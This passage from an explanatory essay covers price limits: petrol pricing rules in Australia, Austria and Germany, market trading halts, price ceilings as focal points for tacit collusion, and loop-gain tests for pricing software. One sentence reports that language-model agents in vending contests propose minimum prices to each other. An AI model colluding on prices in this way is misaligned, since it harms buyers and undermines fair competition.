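Other limits restrict how often or how fast a price may change, without capping the price itself. A limit of one increase a day would not have helped the booksellers, because each already changed its price only once a day. A 5% cap on each daily increase would have made their prices double every 14 days instead of every three. The prices would still have run away, but people would have had longer to notice.

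Several governments have limited how often petrol prices may change, and these rules provide the best evidence on what such limits do. Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, introduced in 2001, requires stations to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. A report for the Parliament of Australia (2008) includes the argument that this discourages stations from raising prices first. The first station to raise its price charges more than its rivals for a whole day, whereas without the rule they could follow within hours.

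Prices continued to cycle despite the law. Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, found that Maskin and Tirole's Edgeworth cycle describes prices well both before the law and under it. De Roos and Katayama (2010) also found large, frequent cycles but concluded that Maskin and Tirole's model can't explain them. Sellers in the model take turns setting prices, while the law makes all stations choose their prices at the same time.

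Perth's petrol price cycle now lasts seven days, compared with five or six weeks in Sydney, according to Holmes in *Particle 101*. BP, the market leader, had tested Thursday price jumps and daily cuts of two cents a litre before the other retailers adopted the same pattern. If all stations raise their prices on the same weekday, nobody has to go first, so the deterrent no longer works. Retailers in Melbourne took much longer to reorganise their price cycle. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes how the leading retailer there raised prices at a handful of stations and waited for competitors to match them. Perth's daily timetable may have made coordination easier.

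### Price rises only at noon in Austria and Germany

Since 2011, Austria has let fuel stations raise prices only once a day but cut them at any time. Researchers disagree about whether the rule lowers prices. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021), in *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act*, estimated what Austrian prices would have been without the rule and found that it lowered them. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, also found an initial reduction, though greater market transparency may later have offset part of it. But in a laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller, the Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits.

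Germany adopted a similar rule on 1 April 2026, after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices. Stations may raise prices only at noon. Before the rule, they changed prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of rises and falls. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, found that the rule reduced these to a single daily cycle, with a jump at noon and the lowest prices late the next morning.

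Jung and colleagues also compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. They defined the margin as the price without taxes minus the wholesale price. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre. With value-added tax, this adds about €3.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The estimate for diesel was 2 to 3 cents but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Margins rose most at small and independent stations.

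The rule applied to every station from the same day, so the researchers had no unaffected German stations for comparison. They had to assume that without the rule, margins would have continued on their earlier path, even though the month included a war and the Easter holidays. They call their results preliminary. The 6-cent figure is reasonable evidence that the rule did not make petrol cheaper, but a less reliable measure of how much more expensive the rule made it.

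A limit on increases can raise prices, as Denter (2026) explains in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*. A station can lower a price that is too high at any time, but must keep one that is too low until the next noon. Suppose a station with no costs would charge $2 when demand is low and $4 when it is high. Demand is low at noon and equally likely to be low or high later. In Denter's model, the station charges about $2.67 at noon, then keeps that price if demand is high and cuts it to $2 if demand is low.

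The expected price, averaged over both periods, is $2.50, the same as without the rule. The model produces a higher average only when high demand is so much stronger than low demand that the station charges the high-demand price from the start and sells nothing while demand is low. Real stations don't turn away all their customers for half a day, so the model explains the high price at noon better than a higher average. The model also leaves out competition.

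The hour at which stations may raise prices also matters. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, used prices from February 2026, which were highest at 7 a.m., when commuters have little choice, and lowest at 7 p.m. If stations could raise prices only at 11 a.m., a cut in the evening would leave them with a low price for the next morning's commuters. In the model, they respond by charging one constant price all day, which gives the lowest average price of any reset hour. Germany chose noon, only an hour later, but did not get a constant price. This is probably because the model assumes that stations reach an equilibrium every hour, which leaves out the gradual undercutting that produces Edgeworth cycles.

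auto motor und sport's *Mittags-Flaute* reports queues before noon and empty station shops afterwards. The motoring club ADAC wants Germany to abolish the rule because the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices has widened, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Spritpreise* (2026). The question of whether to abolish it reached the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, in September 2026, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

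Enforcement has been less of a problem than the number of breaches might suggest. The Bundeskartellamt's *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026) reports that breaches were 21.8% lower in September than in April. About 88% of them occurred within ten minutes of noon, so badly set clocks seem a more likely cause than deliberate evasion.

### Pausing the market

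Stock exchanges can stop trading altogether. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC, the two US regulators that investigated, described a feedback loop. An automated program was selling a large number of index futures at a rate tied to trading volume. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

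At 2:45 p.m., the futures exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many individual shares had no pause. Some fell to a cent because the only buy orders left were placeholders that dealers had never expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The contrast suggests that the pause helped but doesn't prove it, because it comes from a single afternoon and different traders were active in the two markets.

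A pause can help if it gives new buyers time to arrive or lets people check whether a price makes sense. If the same programs resume where they left off, the pause only delays the runaway. For example, the two booksellers' prices would have kept rising after any number of pauses.

Since 2013, US exchanges have kept each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Because the band follows the average, it limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. Pauses also have side effects. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they could not do so reliably while trading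 in the fund or those shares kept pausing.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with this. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. On 7 January, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

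US markets reached their first limit, a 7% fall, on four days in March 2020. Each time, trading resumed and the market did not fall to the second limit at 13%. The Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, and the second one stopped trading until the next day, so investors who wanted to sell had a stronger reason to hurry. Other differences between the two markets could also explain the different outcomes, and prices alone don't show how much of the selling came from fear of the halt.

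### Limits as targets

A public price ceiling can give sellers who might otherwise undercut each other a price to coordinate on without talking. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) studied US credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped interest rates. Its statistical model separates lenders whose rates a cap held down from lenders that could have charged less but matched the cap anyway. The paper concluded that such matching was common early in the decade and became harder to sustain as the market became national.

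The president of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, has given a similar warning about a planned ceiling on fuel prices. If the ceiling is too high, stations may align their prices with it instead of undercutting each other, and if it is too low, it may discourage production or supply. The German cabinet approved the plan in December 2026, according to onvista's *Regeln beim Spritpreisdeckel werden verschärft* (2026). If parliament agrees, the ceiling will apply from early January to the end of March 2027 and could be extended until the end of that year.

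The government will calculate the ceiling every weekday from the cost of buying fuel plus a margin for the station. Stations can't push this ceiling up by raising their own prices, as they could if it were based on average pump prices. But the right margin differs between stations, and the association of independent stations objects that the final version allows too little. Austria exempted independent stations from a temporary cap on margins, which expired at the end of November 2026, according to motornews.at's *Die Regierung stutzt die Spritpreisbremse auf einen kleinen Rest*.

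A maximum price in one seller's private settings is less likely to become a shared target, because rivals can't see it. They may still infer it if the price stays at exactly $200 for weeks, and sellers who use the same software and keep its default maximum will have the same ceiling without having chosen it. Minimum prices can also serve as shared targets, as when language-model agents in vending contests propose them to each other.

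Buyers may also object to floors that keep prices up. In the example with floors of $12 and $10, they pay $11.88. The $12 floor only prevents a loss if the product costs the first seller $12, but it keeps the price at more than twice the cost if the product costs both sellers $5. Buyers have little reason to object when a seller sets its own floor at cost, but a marketplace that imposes one floor on everyone would have to know every seller's costs to avoid setting it too high.

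A badly placed limit can also hide a fault. Book prices that settle at $200 and $199.66 look deliberate to anyone who sees only the final prices. Sellers can avoid this by recording the price the program would have charged without the limit. Here, bordeebook's program would have recorded $253.69 every day. Dividing that by the $200 limit gives 1.268, the loop gain of the original spiral.

### Estimating the loop gain before release

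A seller can check for this kind of instability before it releases a program. It can calculate how strongly its own rule reacts, so it only needs to estimate how far its rival's price moves for each dollar that its own moves. Suppose the new program will change its price by 90 cents for every dollar the rival's price changes, and in logs from the old program the rival moved by 80 cents per dollar on average. The estimated loop gain is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so prices should settle.

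The uncertainty in this estimate matters as much as the average. If the log is short, the plausible range for the rival's reaction might run from 40 cents to $1.20, and the upper end gives a loop gain of 1.08. Four times as much data would roughly halve the range, to between 60 cents and $1, and lower the highest plausible gain to 0.90.

A seller can also overestimate its rival's reaction from its logs. When wholesale costs rise, both sellers may raise their prices even if neither reacts to the other. Cho and Williams' sellers make a similar mistake when random shocks happen to push both prices in the same direction. To avoid it, a seller can run an experiment for a few weeks, tossing a coin to decide whether to raise or lower its price by 2% and recording the rival's next price before its own program responds. Costs and demand don't depend on the coin, so any systematic difference between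 the rival's prices after increases and after cuts must be the rival's reaction. The experiment costs little if the seller's price is already near its most profitable level, because profit changes slowly there.

A single estimate of how a rival reacts may not describe it well. Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations became quicker to answer price cuts, but not increases, in markets where all stations had adopted pricing software. A seller should therefore estimate reactions to cuts and increases separately, and also make separate estimates for when it holds the winning offer and when it doesn't. If it has several rivals, it needs a full table of reactions for the eigenvalue test, including the rivals' reactions to each other.

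Logs don't include rivals that haven't entered the market yet, so the seller should also test the program against simulated rivals that react to its prices. These could include a copy of the program, a seller that undercuts by 1%, one that charges 27% more and one that regularly resets its price. The seller can calculate the strongest reaction its program can tolerate by dividing 1 by the strength of the program's own reaction. A program that moves its price 90 cents for each dollar a rival moves is stable only if the rival moves less than about $1.11 for each dollar the program moves. If the program moved 50 cents, it could tolerate anything below $2. Reacting less strongly protects against unknown rivals, but the seller loses some sales whenever a rival cuts its price.

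The estimate is valid only until the rival changes its rule. If the rival in the example starts moving $1.20 per dollar instead of 80 cents, the loop gain rises from 0.72 to 1.08, and deviations double about every nine rounds. Releasing the new program may itself cause such a change, and the log would not show it because it contains only reactions to the old program. Musolff found that after a seller on Amazon began resetting, rivals' highest prices took two to three months to rise, so a two-week trial would have missed most of their response.

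The seller can keep updating its estimate after release, but the estimate will always lag behind changes in the rival's rule. For example, an estimate based on the last 50 rounds will include data from the old rule until 50 rounds after the change. With a loop gain of 1.08, a $1 deviation will have grown to about $47 by then, unless the price reaches a limit first.
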